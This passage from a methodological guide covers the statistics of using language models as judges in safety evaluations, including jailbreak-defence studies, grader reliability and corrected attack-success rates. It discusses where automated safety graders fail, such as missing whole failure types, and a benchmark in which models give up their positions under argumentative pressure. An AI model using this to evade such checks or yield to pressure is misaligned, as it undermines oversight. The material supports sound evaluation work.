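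| 80% | 68% | 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 52% | 50% | 60% |

In the last row, a coin toss matches human raters almost as well as they match each other, so detecting the difference would take thousands of items.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) presents a benchmark that uses philosophical arguments to push a model into abandoning its position. GPT-4o judges whether the model held firm, partly gave in or gave in completely. Two people both labelled 30 responses, and agreement was modest. On whether the model held firm or gave in, kappa was 0.395 between the two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between a person and the judge. Au and Noronha conclude that most of the error comes from ambiguous cases rather than a systematic fault in the judge.

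Thirty responses are too few to establish that, though it may be right. The two people agreed on 21 of them, which is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 52% to 83%. One changed answer would move their kappa by about 0.07, nearly the gap between 0.395 and 0.469. The larger sample of 152 responses, with 77.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.514, is better evidence that the judge's labels match human labels to some extent.

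Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, looked directly at the hard cases. They tested combinations of defences against jailbreaks, and a model graded each response five times for whether the attack had succeeded. One of the two researchers then labelled 618 responses without seeing the grades:

| Responses | Number | Agreement with the automated label |
|---|---|---|
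| The five grades were split | 341 | 56% (kappa 0.01) |
| The grader had declined to answer, so a second model decided | 197 | 77% |
| The five grades were unanimous (a random sample, half of them successes) | 80 | 79% |

On the split responses, the grader's majority verdict matched the annotator's label no better than chance. The annotator later relabelled 124 responses and gave 93% of them the same label (kappa 0.80), so the labels weren't random. But a consistent annotator can still have an unusual threshold. A second annotator would show whether people in general can settle these cases.

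On this deliberately difficult sample, the grader had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.69 when measured against the annotator's labels. Using the human labels where they existed raised the attacks' success rate by up to six percentage points, depending on the defence. The study's largest effect, a fall from 74% to 3% with one defence, still holds because that defence blocked nearly every attack before there was a response to grade. Smaller differences are less certain. The human labels covered only 584 of 2,400 attempts, and the annotator also disagreed with 17 of the 80 unanimous verdicts, so labelling every attempt could change the rates further.

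The grader tended to refuse when an attack had worked, so counting its refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 points for most defences.

### Can the judge replace a rater?

Agreement figures don't come with a rule for when a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed one. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

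1. Leave out one person, say Rater A.
2. For each item, check whether the judge or Rater A is closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as Rater A, and the share on which Rater A does at least as well as the judge.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than Rater A's share minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost.
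5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge is closer than Rater A on 20 of 100 sets, further away on 25 and equally close on 55. The judge's share is then 75% (20 + 55) and Rater A's is 80% (25 + 55). With an allowance of 0.2, the judge has to beat 60%, and the evidence that it does is strong (p ≈ 0.01). With an allowance of 0.1, it has to beat 70%, and the evidence is too weak (p ≈ 0.23). The result can depend on the allowance, so a team should choose it before seeing the labels.

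Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. But the basic test can pass a judge that catches no bad items if nearly all items are valid, as may be the case in attack datasets. Suppose 95 of 100 items are valid and three raters all spot the five bad ones. A judge that calls everything valid ties with each rater on 95 items and loses on five, so it passes with an allowance of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modification for lopsided labels, but a team should still check recall on the bad items.

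The test also requires the same people to label every item, which rules out much crowdsourced data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement. Their version repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human ratings for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human and mixed panels. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, alpha for the mixed panel is above

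human alpha − 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If the human raters' alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.56. The test doesn't use the raters' identities, so it would suit a design like Petrova and Burden's, in which different people rated different scenarios.

In simulations with 100 items, this test accepted 88% of judges that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 real datasets. With a standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Using each judge's best prompting method raised this to 95 (47%), although choosing the best of several methods on the same items also makes passing by chance more likely. For the DICES chatbot conversations, ten of 11 models lowered the panel's alpha, from 0.20 to between 0.06 and 0.16.

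Passing the test is weak evidence for a judge when the human raters barely agree with each other. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Neither test can detect an error that the raters and the judge share. For example, if both wrongly rate every question about raising agents as innocent, the judge's ratings will match the raters' perfectly on those questions.

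### Correcting the judge's rate

A judge with known error rates can still give a useful estimate. *Specificity* is the share of harmless responses that the judge correctly leaves unflagged. The rate it reports is then

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

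Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for automated judges. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 labels 60% of attacks as successful. The corrected rate is 0.40/0.70, or 57%. Among 1,000 attacks with 571 successes, this judge would flag 514 of the successes and 86 of the 429 failures, for a total of 600.

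The correction is small here only because the judge's false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. If 5% of attacks had succeeded, the same judge would report 23.5%. The judge also understates differences between models, since it would report true rates of 30% and 50% as 41% and 55%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the uncertainty of the corrected rate. If θ is the corrected rate, p the reported rate, and q₁ and q₀ the sensitivity and specificity, its variance is approximately

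[p(1 − p)/n + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

The judge scores n responses, and people label m₁ successful and m₀ failed attacks to measure its error rates. Scoring more responses shrinks only the first term. With 200 randomly chosen human labels and an unlimited number of judged responses, the corrected 57% has a margin of error of about ±7 points. The same 200 labels would give that margin without a judge, so in this example the judge doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

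Lee and colleagues found that this can happen with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected rate to beat human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 0.85 to have any advantage.

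The method is useful mainly because a team can reuse old labels when the attack success rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how the correction can mislead when those error rates differ. Suppose two chatbots both have a true breach rate of 30%, but the judge has a specificity of 0.80 for the first and 0.70 for the second, perhaps because the second refuses at greater length. The judge reports breach rates of 41% and 48%. Correcting both with the first chatbot's error rates gives 30% and 40%, which widens a false gap from 7 points to 10. In Fiedler's own test on biology questions, a comparison that used shared error rates ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

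*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments made the same point, measured the model's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 pairs, and applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 pairs had two human-written comments, and the paper acknowledges that it didn't test whether the error rates hold for such pairs.

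If a judge reliably catches one failure in five, finding no flags in 1,000 responses would put the true failure rate below about 1.5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that a reported rate of zero gives no upper limit on the true rate without separate human labels. That is too strong for such a judge, but it holds if the judge misses a whole type of failure. Only people reading unflagged responses can find those failures.

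### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another way of combining the two sources in 2023, called *prediction-powered inference*. It also works for ratings on a scale:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled items + average of (human rating − judge's rating) on the labelled items

Suppose the judge gives 10,000 of the bakery's sets an average realism of 4.6. On another 200 sets, drawn at random from the same pool, people give an average of 3.9 and the judge 4.7. The judge scores these sets 0.8 points too high, so the estimate for the pool is 4.6 − 0.8 = 3.8. This is slightly below the human average of 3.9 because the judge's scores suggest that the 200 sets were a little more realistic than the 10,000.

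A poor judge can add more noise than information, so a later version controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled items − judge's average on labelled items)

With λ at 0, the estimate uses only the human ratings, and with λ at 1, it is the same as before. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate even if the judge is biased, and that a suitable λ makes the estimate at least as precise as one based on human ratings alone.

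The number of human labels this saves depends on the correlation r between the judge's scores and the human scores. If the judge scores a very large pool, the best λ reduces the variance from V/n to V(1 − r²)/n, where V is the variance of the human scores and n is the number of labelled items. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same result as a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by about r² × 100%. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the labels, 0.5 saves 25% and 0.7 saves 49%. Petrova and Burden's correlation of 0.84 would save about 71%, but they chose scenarios with widely spread scores, so the correlation over their whole benchmark may well be lower.

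The judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 makes a useful comparison. When 57% of attacks succeed, its verdicts have a correlation of 0.71 with the human labels, so prediction-powered inference needs only half as many labels:

| Method, with 200 random human labels and a very large judged pool | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Corrected judge's rate | ±6.9 points |
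| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | ±4.9 points |

The 200 labels now give an estimate as precise as 400 labels would without the judge. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this larger number the effective sample size. The rate correction does worse because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors, not to estimate directly how often attacks succeed.

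However, prediction-powered inference has the stricter requirement that the labelled items represent the pool. Suppose the labels come from an old batch in which 50% of attacks succeeded, but only 20% succeed in the new batch. The judge marks 55% of the old batch as successful and 34% of the new one. The basic version subtracts the old error of 5 points and gives 29%, while the rate correction gives the correct 20%.

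A team can save slightly more human labels with the same judge by storing its probabilities instead of only its final labels. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, compared the two when estimating how labels varied between groups of texts. Using probabilities saved roughly a further 6% to 12% of human labels on two datasets, and usually less on a third, about hate speech. The judge's scores can also help a team choose which texts people read. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends first using the scores to organise a simple human sample, and adding more elaborate corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile.

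These methods give averages and rates, not verdicts on individual sets, and any mistakes in the human labels carry over into the result.

### Several judges instead of a panel

Different automated judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a large panel of them may be worth only a few human raters. Li and colleagues asked 32 models to label 3,000 items from three language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item already had labels from 100 people. The researchers compared the share of models that chose each label with the share of people, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would come equally close. The models were equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three tasks. A different group of 32 judges was equivalent to 1.5 people when labeling toxic comments.

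Because of these shared errors, adding judges hardly helps. If new judges resembled the existing ones, doubling the panel to 64 would add the equivalent of at most about 0.1 of a human rater. The result was no better when Li and colleagues counted only whether each judge chose the most common human label. By that measure, the 32 judges were worth about two independent votes.

Choosing a panel's judges carefully helps a little. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with models that were less accurate individually but made different mistakes. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, but the researchers chose and scored them on the same items.

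Passing a replacement test doesn't justify replacing the whole panel with automated judges. Omar and colleagues replaced only one rating in three, and people supplied the other two. Three copies of a judge that always gives the same answer would agree perfectly, so their ratings couldn't show how people differ. GPT-4o's ratings of the bomb questions already fell in a much narrower range than people's. Different judges can instead disagree too much, as did the three that barely agreed about the realism of coding audits.

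Automated judges can still help decide which sets people should check. If several judges disagree about a set, or one judge gives a different answer when run again, the bakery should send that set to human raters first. It should also send them a random sample of the sets on which every judge agrees, because Alotaibi and Ahmed's annotator rejected about a fifth of the unanimous verdicts.
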